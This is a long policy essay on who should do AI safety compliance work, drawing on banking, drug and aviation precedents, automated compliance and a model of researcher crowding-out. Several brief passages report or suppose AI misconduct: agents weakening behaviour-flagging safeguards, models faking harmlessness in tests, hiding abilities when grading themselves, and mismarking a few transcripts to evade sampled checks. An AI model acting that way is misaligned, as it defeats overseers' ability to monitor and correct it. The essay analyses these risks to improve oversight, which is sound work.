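Anthropic's arrangements with outside evaluators give some idea of who the candidates are. According to 春夏冬, since October it has given a six-person team from METR roughly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. They have company hardware and desks, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk. The company compares them to the examiners whom supervisors place inside the largest banks. It withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can publish its analysis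 without permission, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories agreed in advance.

METR has the skill to judge a safety argument, but it has only about 35 staff, according to Gyges, so METR's team at Anthropic is roughly a sixth of the organisation. METR would have to grow a great deal to do the same for every large developer.

METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges argues that METR would have to recuse itself if held to the standard for financial auditors. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. It refuses cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth a lot of money. These are serious objections to making METR a legally required auditor, but less persuasive reasons to dismiss its reviews, which have repeatedly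 criticised Anthropic's evidence in public. Sceptics can reply that METR still agreed each time that the risk was low.

Specialist reviewers could cover part of an audit. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed the section on chemical and biological risks in Anthropic's February report. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's assessment that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 enabling a catastrophe was very small but not negligible for known weapons, and low but with substantial uncertainty for new ones. Using biosecurity experts for such reviews doesn't take anyone away from alignment research, but this review covered only one section of one report and took a lot of work at both organisations.

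Large consulting firms are entering the market too. In September Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture and its AI unit, Faculty, to evaluate models and test safeguards, among other things. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this area over five years, which could pay for a lot of training as well as recruitment. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it assesses or depend on it for money, but it pays for Accenture's work itself. It would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither exists yet. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, so taking fees from a developer might not by itself rule a firm out in Illinois.

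Anthropic also expects evaluators to understand how evaluations fail, and gives the example of a model that pretends to be harmless during tests. An audit firm would have to hire people with that knowledge or train them. How many it needs depends on what its auditors must assess. If they only report whether a developer did what its framework promised, a firm could use a few specialists across many clients, but it could also give a clean report to a company that ran all the tests it promised even if those tests were useless. If auditors must judge whether the model is safe enough, every audit will need people who can do what METR's reviewers did.

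### Could generalists write it and researchers review it?

The obvious danger in leaving these documents to compliance staff is that they may describe each test accurately and satisfy every clause of the statute, but still leave the reader with no idea whether the model is dangerous. Karnofsky saw a related danger in voluntary policies, where people who have to carry out a requirement they think is unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and forget its purpose. Anthropic's new policy also doesn't force the company to write good risk reports. Karnofsky hopes that outside readers will compare different companies' reports and embarrass the companies that write bad ones.

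Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made a similar complaint about the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for regulators. He said it is weaker than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company needed a separate framework for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the exchange. The weakness Calvin describes may well be deliberate, in which case more researchers would not have fixed it.

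Generalists can still write the case well if researchers briefly review their work. METR's October review is good evidence for this. Three people, working from a single document in what they called a lightweight exercise, found several serious weaknesses. A company's own researchers could provide similar criticism before publication and leave the rewriting to someone else.

But a brief review is much more likely to reveal a weak argument than a missing fact. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses some of Anthropic's August disclosures, including that training had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had in one instance run without monitoring. The danger of unmonitored agents is obvious, but a policy writer might mistake the point about grading for a minor training detail and leave it out in good faith. A model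 that gets better grades for reassuring reasoning may learn to write it whatever the model is doing, and staff who read that reasoning to check on the model would then be less likely to notice a problem.

A researcher who spent an hour on the draft wouldn't notice the omission unless she happened to know how the company had trained the model. So before drafting, the writer needs to ask each of the people who trained and tested the model what could make their results misleading. One of them should then read the finished argument, with enough time to go back to the data. This takes longer than the hour or so needed to correct a summary, but far less time than writing the report, and the programme manager can still do most of the drafting.

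## How banks, drug makers and aircraft makers staff technical compliance

Other regulated industries have had decades to decide how much technical compliance to leave to generalists. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) measured the share of American companies' staff spending that went to following government rules between 2002 and 2014. It found that compliance specialists did only a small part of this work.

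### Counting compliance by task

The measure uses O*NET, a US government database that describes each occupation by its tasks, about 22 on average. Trebbi and colleagues searched the descriptions for words such as "regulation", "statute" and "permit", removed false matches by hand, and were left with 829 regulatory tasks out of 19,636. They scored a task 1 if it mentions regulation outright and 0.75 if it mentions only something like licences, then lowered the score if the task also has other purposes. They estimate the share of working time that people in an occupation spend on regulation by averaging the scores of all its tasks, weighted by importance. Compliance officers have the highest share, at 34.3%, and lawyers have 20.4%.

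A firm's compliance share then depends on whom it employs and what it pays them:

compliance share = Σ(*r* × *n* × *w*) / Σ(*n* × *w*)

Here *r* is an occupation's regulatory share, *n* is the number of employees in it and *w* is their wage. If a firm has ten employees on equal pay, and one is a lawyer while the other nine have no regulatory tasks, its compliance share is a tenth of the lawyer's 20.4%, or about 2%.

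By this measure, the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on compliance. A broader version, which includes tax and counts every regulatory task in full, gives 3.33%. OECD economists later applied the same approach to the whole American wage bill and got 4.2% for 2024 (Andrews, Duran-Franch and Turban, 2025, *Time for a regulatory reset*).

Trebbi and colleagues treated the 25 occupations with the highest regulatory shares as specialists, a generous definition that includes head cooks and crossing guards. Specialists' share of compliance work almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000, but it reaches only roughly 15% in the largest firms. People such as benefits managers, nurse practitioners and insurance clerks do the rest in the course of other jobs.

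The 15% is probably too low, because it implies that compliance officers spend only a third of their time on compliance, and few can really spend so little. But even if specialists spend three times as long on it as the measure implies, and everyone else's figure is right, other people still do most of the work and specialists do about 35%.

This counts against the idea that a compliance department can take over everything a law requires, but it is much weaker evidence that researchers have to do the rest. For example, a restaurant manager who checks the kitchen against the hygiene rules is doing compliance work, though she is not a compliance specialist and needs no research skill.

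The method also can't detect when people in the same occupation start doing more compliance work, which matters for AI. It assigns each occupation the same regulatory share in every firm and every year, so a firm's figure changes only when its mix of staff or their pay changes. After American drug rules became stricter in 2007 and 2008, the compliance share at drug makers rose by 0.27 percentage points compared with other chemical manufacturers, so drug makers must have shifted their spending towards occupations that handle regulation. If their statisticians also began to spend every Friday answering the regulator's questions, the figure would not include that time. Nor would it include the time of an alignment researcher who dropped her own project for a month to work on a Model Report.

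Rules that state who must do the technical work are more helpful here, and banking, drug development and aviation all have them.

### Banks: quants who check other quants

In banking, a model is a statistical method that turns data into an estimate, such as how many borrowers will default. In the 2008 financial crisis, some of these models badly underestimated losses on subprime mortgages. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance, SR 11-7, that called for "effective challenge" of a bank's models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April and kept the idea.

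Effective challenge means that experts critically examine a model and get its faults corrected. They need the expertise to understand the model, the independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. They check whether the model's assumptions make sense, compare its estimates with what later happened, and keep monitoring it in use. Internal auditors separately assess whether this checking is rigorous and follows the bank's policies, generally without repeating the validation. Banks therefore already separate review of the argument from review of the procedure, while AI developers are only beginning to get both kinds of review.

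The new guidance isn't enforceable in itself, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies can still act against a bank whose poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Bank model validators come from the same pool as the people who build the models. Butcher (2017), in *Morgan Stanley man escapes 'model validation' for big job*, reported that most validators were quants, the mathematically trained staff who build financial models, and that they would rather have been supporting traders. One senior quant told her that validation meant low pay and difficulty moving into the front office, where the trading happens. The man in the headline, who had a Princeton doctorate and had run model review at two large banks, left validation to become head of risk at a Chinese bank in Hong Kong. This is a nine-year-old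 trade article with one anonymous source on pay, but surveys of banks also suggest that validation has trouble attracting people.

In an early survey of 62 banks, about 72% named talent as a challenge in validating models, more than named cost. American Banker's *Talent gap poses challenge as banks seek to validate their models* reported that financial technology firms and tech giants were drawing candidates away, so banks were outsourcing more of the work. When RMA, a banking trade association, asked 100 senior risk leaders similar questions in 2024, cost was now the most common obstacle to expanding validation, at 69%, with talent at 56%. The two are hard to separate, since a bank that offered more money would presumably find more quants.

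Banks in the survey with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people validating models and wanted another 18. Thirteen years after SR 11-7, they were still about 14% short of the staff they thought they needed. Some banks coped by giving validators work outside their competence, which leads to bad checking. The shortage seems to have continued. In a more recent study by ProSight, the association that succeeded RMA after a merger, banks of all sizes had fewer people managing model risk than they wanted, and most also wanted more support staff who don't validate anything. This suggests that generalists are useful to validators even where they can't replace them.

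Validators are also a tiny part of bank compliance. In a 2014 letter quoted by Trebbi and colleagues, JPMorgan's chief executive told shareholders that the bank would add 13,000 employees in three years for regulation, compliance and control. A validation team of 115 is less than 1% of that. The comparison is rough, and much of a bank's compliance work, such as looking for money laundering, has no counterpart at an AI developer. Still, an industry can have a very large compliance workforce and need only a few people with rare technical skills.

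Effective challenge carries over to AI quite well. METR's reviewers did something very similar when they questioned Anthropic's evidence, although as outsiders they had less power to get changes made. Standing may be the hardest of the three conditions for an AI company to meet. If a junior evaluator who reports to the head of product finds a serious fault, the company could still release the model on schedule. More banks now keep validation in an independent control group, with 85% of RMA's respondents doing so in 2024, up from 64% in 2022.

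In banking, people who check models want to build them, so a rule that requires checking does little to reduce the number of builders. But many alignment researchers care about whether models are safe and might be happy to spend their time evaluating them. A law requiring evaluations could therefore pull them out of research more easily than SR 11-7 pulled quants away from trading.

Some AI developers may also have to review their models more often than banks do. About half the banks in RMA's survey fully validated their riskiest models every two years, and a quarter did so once a year. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice may have to reassess its most capable models every six months. But the banks had an average of 175 models each, while a frontier developer has only a handful that matter. Banks also complain about spending scarce staff time on models of limited importance,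 as Risk.net reported in *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*. The Code's exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" should spare AI developers some of that work.

### Drug makers: the statistician and the submission

ICH E9, a 1998 guideline on statistics in drug trials, was written by a body in which drug regulators and the industry agree on technical standards. It makes "an appropriately qualified and experienced statistician" responsible for all the statistical work in a trial. The statistician needs enough training and experience to apply the guideline's principles, but doesn't need a licence.

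One of her first jobs is to work out how many patients the trial needs. Suppose the company hopes that its drug will lower blood pressure by half a standard deviation. By convention, she might accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect that isn't there and a 10% chance of missing one that is. The standard formula for comparing two equal groups then gives

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.5² ≈ 84

patients in each group. She also specifies the main outcome and the analysis before anyone knows which patients got the drug. Otherwise the company could try twenty outcomes and report the one that looked best.

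Regulatory affairs staff manage the application itself. They assemble the documents in the format regulators have agreed on, track deadlines and handle the correspondence. If the regulator asks why the trial counted dropouts as failures, a regulatory affairs specialist logs the question and checks what the company has said about it before. The statistician reruns the analysis under other assumptions and drafts the answer. The specialist then checks that the draft answers the question and sends it. A developer could answer the AI Office's questions about escaped agents in much the same way, with a researcher in the statistician's place.

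Regulatory affairs specialists and statisticians have separate careers. American occupational statistics class regulatory affairs specialists as compliance officers, while statisticians aren't among the 25 specialist occupations that Trebbi and colleagues identified. The professional credentials available to each group certify quite different knowledge. Statisticians choose the statistical method, while regulatory affairs staff handle tasks such as numbering the appendices.

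This is the best precedent for splitting a Model Report between a programme manager and researchers. It is also mildly reassuring about crowding out, because a drug company needs statisticians anyway to learn whether its drug works. The regulator's demand for good statistics therefore adds less work than the length of an application suggests. The same is true of an AI developer that would have tested its models even if no law required it.

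AI regulators could fairly easily copy the idea of a named, responsible expert. The Code of Practice sets qualifications for an evaluation team as a whole, so no one person has to vouch for the method. A rule like E9's would make one qualified person answerable for whether the tests could have detected the danger. That might take only one senior evaluator per model, but she would need time to examine the tests properly and would be hard to replace.

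The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also employs its own statisticians, who can reanalyse a drug maker's trial data, so a company that gave the statistics to an unqualified person would probably get caught. The AI Office's small safety unit would find it hard to repeat every developer's evaluations, so AI developers are under less pressure to use well-qualified people.

### Aircraft makers: engineers who act for the regulator

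Under US aviation law, an aircraft manufacturer must show that its design complies, using calculations, ground tests and flight tests. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then decides whether the design complies, but it can delegate that finding to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's own engineers. Large manufacturers run and pay whole units of such engineers under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization.

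The FAA delegates compliance findings to working engineers with years of experience in a speciality such as structures or flight controls. Of the three industries, aviation comes closest to having a single talent pool, because an engineer who designs one aircraft could make the compliance findings on the next. Delegation spares the FAA from hiring thousands of engineers, but it doesn't reduce the number the work requires.

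Delegation depends on written standards. For example, a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely has to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. If a system has two independent channels, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, so the system passes. Because the standard already sets how much risk is acceptable to the public, the engineer's job is to judge whether the two channels are really independent, which is still difficult.

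The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong. Two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after automatic flight-control software acted on false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct such a fault. The US House transportation committee's final investigation report in 2020 described an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the responding engineers with delegated authority said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had roughly 1,500 people in these roles, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50.

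The rules already required manufacturers to protect delegated engineers from interference and conflicting duties, and Congress strengthened those rules in 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual engineers, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face fines. The delegated engineers had the right training before the crashes, so Congress was trying to make them more independent.

None of the AI laws lets a company's researchers make findings for a regulator, but the idea will tempt any government that can't match the pay at AI companies. The regulator wouldn't have to recruit, but alignment research would still lose people's time. If two people on a ten-person alignment team spend half their time on official findings, the team loses one full-time researcher, just as it would if the regulator had hired her. She might even be harder to replace, since an outsider would take months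 to learn the company's systems.

An alignment researcher with delegated authority would also have more discretion than an aircraft engineer. No published standard sets an acceptable likelihood that a model will deceive its developer, or a way to measure that likelihood. She would have to choose the standard as well as apply it, while her employer waited to release the model. Boeing's engineers felt pressure even though their standards were much clearer.

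### Methods that can be taught

An employer can hire a statistician or a structural engineer based on a degree and some relevant experience, because universities teach methods that most of the profession accepts. AI evaluation has nothing comparable yet, partly because evaluators often have little to check their judgement against.

| Technical judgement | Who makes it | What they can check it against |
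|---|---|---|
| Is the bank's model reliable? | Quant | Actual losses and defaults |
| Does the drug work? | Statistician | Patients' results, under a plan fixed in advance |
| Is the aircraft system safe enough? | Delegated engineer | Published standards, ground and flight tests |
| Could the AI model help with an attack? | Biologist or security specialist, with an engineer | Human experts' performance on the same tasks |
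| Would the AI model deceive its developer? | Alignment researcher | No agreed standard |

Climate risk gave banks some experience of staffing a field whose methods weren't settled. When regulators began to ask about it, banks found that their quants might not have the right expertise, and they began to poach staff from one another. One head of climate modelling got 15 candidates to sign job offers in a year, then lost five of them to better offers elsewhere, Risk.net reported in *Growing regulatory focus fuels climate risk staffing fight*. The quants were good at mathematics but didn't know the new subject, and few people could teach it to them.

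The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators were even more cautious about AI. Their April guidance covers traditional statistical models and simpler kinds of AI, but leaves out generative and agentic systems because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks had been more confident. In RMA's 2024 survey, 61% of respondents said validating AI and machine-learning tools was no different from validating a classic model, although these tools include systems much simpler than a chatbot. Only 44% said they always validated such tools.

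Bank validators could be good recruits for AI evaluation. They know statistics, they are used to looking for faults in other people's models, and some of them apparently feel stuck. They would have to learn elicitation and how to read a model's transcripts, and they would need a security specialist's help to test hacking ability. If a frontier developer hired ten of them, alignment research would lose no staff, only the hours its researchers spent training them.

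Those hours may be the main burden in the early years. In 1962 Congress began to require evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug works, and E9 came 36 years later. The methods were still being developed in 2019, when the guideline gained an addendum on how to define a drug's effect when patients stop taking it or switch to another treatment. Somebody had to work out those methods before ordinary statisticians could apply them. In AI, the people able to work out such methods for deception and loss of control are mostly alignment researchers. They could end up designing the tests, running them, writing the standards and teaching newcomers all at once. The share of compliance work that needs researchers could therefore be much higher now than it will be once newcomers can take courses.

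Specialists could fairly soon write standard tests of AI models' chemistry or hacking skills for a larger number of trained evaluators to run, as happens with drug trial statistics. This division of work is less likely for deception tests, because an AI model, unlike a drug, might recognise that it is being tested and behave better until the regulator has approved it. Alignment researchers would then have to keep inventing new tests.

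## Which compliance tasks AI systems can take over

Developers may not have to hire or train people for all of this work, because AI models can already do some of it. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. They say they are on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that AI progress will lower the cost of obeying AI laws.

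In automated compliance, AI systems are expected to run safety evaluations, compile the results into transparency reports, watch for incidents and report them to regulators. They would also track changes in the law, turn new duties into company procedures and train staff. Some of the technical tasks are close to alignment research, such as interpretability and alignment methods in which one model's feedback helps train another.

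O'Keefe and Frazier exclude physical work, such as guarding a data centre, and work that inherently needs human input, such as red-teaming in which people devise the attacks. They also exclude fixed waiting periods. If a law forbids a company to release a model's weights for six months, AI can't shorten the wait. The delay could cost the company a lot of money, but it doesn't take anyone away from alignment research, because researchers can work on their own projects in the meantime. Of the three exclusions, only work that needs human input is likely to take up researchers' time.

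### Rules that wait for automation

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose "automatability triggers", clauses that would delay some rules until AI can do most of the work of complying with them. Their example is a bill that would fine people for exporting a model's weights without authorisation if the model makes a novice 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halves the cost of doing so. Experts now have to test for this largely by hand, which a small company might not be able to afford. The bill would therefore take effect a month after the US commerce secretary found that a good enough automated test existed. Such a test would flag at most 1% of harmless models, miss at most 1% of dangerous ones, and cost at most $10,000 per model.

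The 1% limit on misses would be very hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, somebody would have to try it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous and find no misses. Nobody is likely to have 300 such models. Confirming that even one model is dangerous would take a slow trial with human novices, which is the work the test would replace. So specialists would still have plenty to do, though only once for the whole industry instead of once for each developer. For pathogens, most of these specialists would be biologists. A similar trigger for deception would need alignment researchers, who don't yet agree on how to tell a deceptive model from an honest one.

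O'Keefe and Frazier admit that a dangerous ability might arrive before the tool that tests for it, so the rule would come too late. They also note that a malicious developer could train a model to maximise the tool's score. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all set fixed dates for their laws instead.

### Ohm's stronger claim

A few months earlier, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm had gone further. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) predicts that AI will push compliance costs so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. He reasons that most compliance work is legal work, and that it tends to be simpler and more routine than other legal work. For example, American law schools offer one-year degrees in compliance, while a full law degree takes three years. If AI is starting to automate what lawyers do, compliance should be even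 easier to automate.

Ohm then goes through the EU AI Act and concludes that AI can at least partly automate every supposedly burdensome duty in it. But most of his examples come from the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Those rules require a lot of technical documentation, summaries of training data and instructions for users, all of which a language model can draft. He doesn't work through frontier developers' duties, such as finding out whether a model would deceive its overseers.

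Ohm also defines a compliance burden narrowly, as paperwork and office work, including work that takes judgement. He leaves out any change a law requires in what a company does or builds. If a city bans facial recognition, for example, he doesn't count the cost of dismantling the police's cameras. It isn't clear whether this definition covers model evaluations. If they count as a change in what the company does, Ohm could be right that compliance will cost almost nothing, even though researchers would still spend months on tests.

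O'Keefe and Frazier agree with much of this, but they argue that compliance isn't free yet, so a forecast that it will be doesn't much help a lawmaker who has to decide whether to regulate now. They also expect the costs that AI can't remove to be larger than Ohm does. Ohm concedes that AI can't fully automate scrutiny by a board, review by an oversight committee or consultation with the public, and that cybersecurity will need human experts for now.

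*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that manual methods will prove unsustainable as AI systems and the laws about them grow more complex, but it doesn't give a date. O'Keefe and Frazier don't give one either. In LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of their paper, they say it is hard to tell when automated compliance will arrive or how quickly costs will fall before then.

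### What AI agents could do by late 2026

Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI, which in November published the estimated share of research tasks its agents completed without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, that share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

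The success rate also varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The monitoring result is encouraging for O'Keefe and Frazier, since watching a training run is a lot like watching for incidents. But it is hard to guess which tasks agents will do well. Coding is one of AI's strengths, so anyone ranking these tasks in advance might well have put them in the opposite order.

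OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement could come from better delegation. The figures also cover only tasks that somebody thought worth delegating, and agents would probably do worse on a random sample of a researcher's work.

METR tracks the same progress with a benchmark of models' "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would probably take people far longer than the old ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, and some abilities are still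 improving exponentially.

METR's benchmark suggests that models can handle much longer tasks than they manage inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths at a stricter 80% success rate, and those extrapolated from the benchmark were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. The likely reason is that benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and checkable answers, while real work at a company is messier. Compliance work is closer to the messy kind, since an agent preparing a Model Report would have to find out which of three versions of a test the team actually ran, and perhaps whom to ask.

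The exact horizons are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated speed of progress is therefore more certain than any single horizon.

Another of METR's tests is more relevant to compliance than any of these lengths. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a little like judging whether a safety case holds up. METR's staff are demanding judges, and a developer that only wants to adapt last year's pathogen test needs less originality. Still, the models did worst at designing tests,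 the part of compliance that most needs research skill.

OpenAI's researchers made similar complaints in interviews for the November report, criticising the agents' research judgement and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas people had come up with the sampled ideas behind the earlier GPT-6 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas, so the agents' weakness in research judgement may not last.

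For now, agents are best suited to the engineering work in an evaluation, such as keeping hundreds of attempts running and finding out why a tool crashed. That could free some engineers to work on alignment experiments.

### Whose time automation saves

Whether automation supports the case for separate pools depends on which tasks AI takes over first. Suppose a model release takes 100 days of compliance work. Compliance staff spend 60 days drafting and filing, and researchers spend 10 days writing up results and 30 testing and judging the model. The table shows what happens if AI removes four-fifths of all the writing and filing, and then if it also halves the testing and judging.

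| | Compliance staff | Researchers | Researchers' share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 60 days | 40 days | 40% |
| AI does most of the writing and filing | 12 days | 32 days | 73% |
| AI also does half the testing and judging | 12 days | 17 days | 59% |

In the second row, researchers do a much larger share of the compliance work, although they spend less time on it than before. Judging by the share alone, automation would seem to have made the problem worse. Lawyers and programme managers lose most of their work, as Ohm expects.

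However, drafting may not be automated first. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median researcher generated over 50 times as much. This is weak evidence about who saves more time, since an agent can produce a lot of text while debugging an experiment, whereas a regulatory filing is short. Lawyers also have good reason to adopt AI more slowly. A company that published an AI's draft without reading it might struggle to use California's good-faith defence if the draft turned out to be false.

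AI also makes each day of a researcher's time more valuable. If it doubles the alignment work she gets done in a day, each day she spends on compliance takes away twice as much research. The 32 days in the second row would then take away as much research as 64 days do without automation, which is more than the original 40. The 17 days in the third row would take away as much as 34, slightly less than the original. So automating the paperwork could increase the amount of alignment research lost to compliance unless AI also speeds up the tests.

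A doubling isn't far-fetched. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But this measures how fast the models improved, not whether alignment researchers became twice as productive. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

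A researcher who moves to compliance for a month can leave agents working on her own project, so it loses less progress. For over two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. But the agents still need her help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, shows that people had to step in at least once in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If both alignment research and compliance come down to judging results, they will compete for the same people's limited time.

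### Evidence from the model under test

In AI safety, the system doing the compliance work may be the one under assessment, or a closely related model. This conflict of interest doesn't arise when a bank's software fills in a form about the bank's lending. A model that has learned to hide its abilities could also hide them when it grades its own tests. Even an honest model may share blind spots with a successor trained on similar data.

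On 20 October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over compliance tasks that include monitoring for incidents, but these agents weakened that kind of monitoring while doing other work.

Having a person check a sample of an AI system's work is a good way to catch accidental errors, but it can easily miss deliberate concealment. Suppose a model marks 2,000 test transcripts and a researcher re-marks a random 200. If she finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the model got fewer than about 1.5% wrong. But concealing something might require mismarking only three transcripts, and her sample would have only a 27% chance of including any of them. Better checks would be to plant transcripts of bad behaviour and see whether the model reports them,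 or to have another company's model mark the same set. A programme manager could organise either check, but deciding whether the planted examples are realistic, or whether the second model has the same weakness, takes someone who knows the research.

Developers already use AI to produce some of the evidence they publish about their own AI. OpenAI used an AI classifier to grade whether its agents had succeeded, and its September figures counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. Anthropic relied partly on Claude's own ratings to estimate how much of the company's AI research Claude leads, meaning that it completes most of a task under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that the estimate for August was 26%, compared with less than 1% six months earlier. These figures matter for safety because they help show how close the companies are to AI that improves itself.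 An error in Claude's ratings could make Anthropic look safer or more dangerous than it is, so somebody has to compare the ratings with what the engineers actually did.

Mathematics gives some idea of how much checking AI-written technical work can need. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and it made more corrections later in the month. Many of the proofs had formal versions that a computer can check line by line. A safety case has no such version, and when a company redacts its evidence, only a handful of outsiders can look for mistakes.

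## How many researchers compliance would take from alignment

A rough estimate of the loss to alignment research takes five numbers:

L = H × r × (1 − b) × (1 − a) × k

L is the number of full-time researchers that alignment loses. The table defines the other letters and gives each an illustrative value, to show how the calculation works before we look for better values.

| Letter | Meaning | Illustrative value |
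|---|---|---|
| H | All compliance work at frontier developers and their outside evaluators, in FTE | 240 |
| r | Research-level share of that work | 0.3 |
| b | Part of the researchers' work that they would have done without the law | 0.5 |
| a | Part of the remainder that AI takes over | 0.25 |
| k | Researchers lost to alignment for each one who goes into compliance | 2/3 |

Researchers do 72 of the 240 FTE of compliance work. They would have done half of that anyway, which leaves 36 FTE. AI does a quarter of the remaining work, which leaves 27. If two-thirds of those researchers would otherwise have worked on alignment, the field loses 18 people, or 3% of its 600.

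The result depends heavily on the research-level share. At 0.1 the loss is 6 people, or 1% of the field, and at 0.6 it is 36, or 6%. The last three factors can only reduce the loss, so alignment can't lose more than H × r, even if the estimates of those factors are badly wrong. With the values in the table, that maximum is 72 people, or 12% of the field.

Both a and b cover only the researchers' part of compliance work. If AI drafts nearly all the paperwork but runs few of the difficult tests, a is small. No company drew up a statement of its owners for New York before the law required one, but several were already testing their models for dangerous abilities, so b is probably higher than the figure for all compliance work.

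### Why one hire costs alignment less than one researcher

When compliance employers hire researchers, pay rises, which attracts people from other fields. These newcomers fill some of the new jobs, so alignment loses fewer people than compliance gains.

Let N be the number of alignment researchers and C the number that compliance employers want, with C much smaller than N. The extra demand raises pay by a proportion p. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%, so εpN people enter the field. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which alignment employers cut their staff when pay rises by 1%, so they end up with ηpN fewer researchers. These two groups together have to fill the C posts:

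εpN + ηpN = C, so p = C / (N(ε + η))

Alignment loses ηpN researchers. Dividing that by C gives the loss per hire:

k = η / (ε + η)

The example uses ε = 0.5 and η = 1, which makes k two-thirds. If compliance needs 27 researchers from a field of 600, pay rises by 3%. Nine people enter the field, and alignment employers have 18 fewer researchers.

An η of 1 is a sensible guess for a nonprofit with a fixed budget. If it has $3 million for salaries, it can employ ten researchers at $300,000 each but only nine at $333,000. A frontier developer can more easily pay the extra, so its η is probably lower. At an η of 0.3, k falls to 0.375 and the loss in the example falls from 18 people to 10. If developers do have a lower η than nonprofits and universities, compliance would take more of its researchers from those institutions than from the companies the laws cover.

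The value of ε depends on how long people have to respond. In the month before a Model Report is due, hardly anybody new can learn the work, so ε is close to zero and k is close to 1. Over several years, higher pay could bring in machine-learning engineers and physicists, and k would fall.

The best-known evidence that the supply of researchers responds slowly is Goolsbee (1998), *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Most R&D spending goes on salaries. Using American survey data on scientists' pay, Goolsbee found that government R&D spending raised that pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely related to defence. Part of the money therefore bought the same research at a higher price. Studies that ignored this may have overstated the effect of government spending by 30 to 50%.

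The study also describes something very like crowding out. Companies that got no government money still had to pay their scientists more, so they did less research of their own. Postrel, citing the study in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, notes that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers didn't get the same rises, because their work had little to do with defence. AI laws could similarly raise pay for people who can test a model for deception while doing little for other machine-learning researchers.

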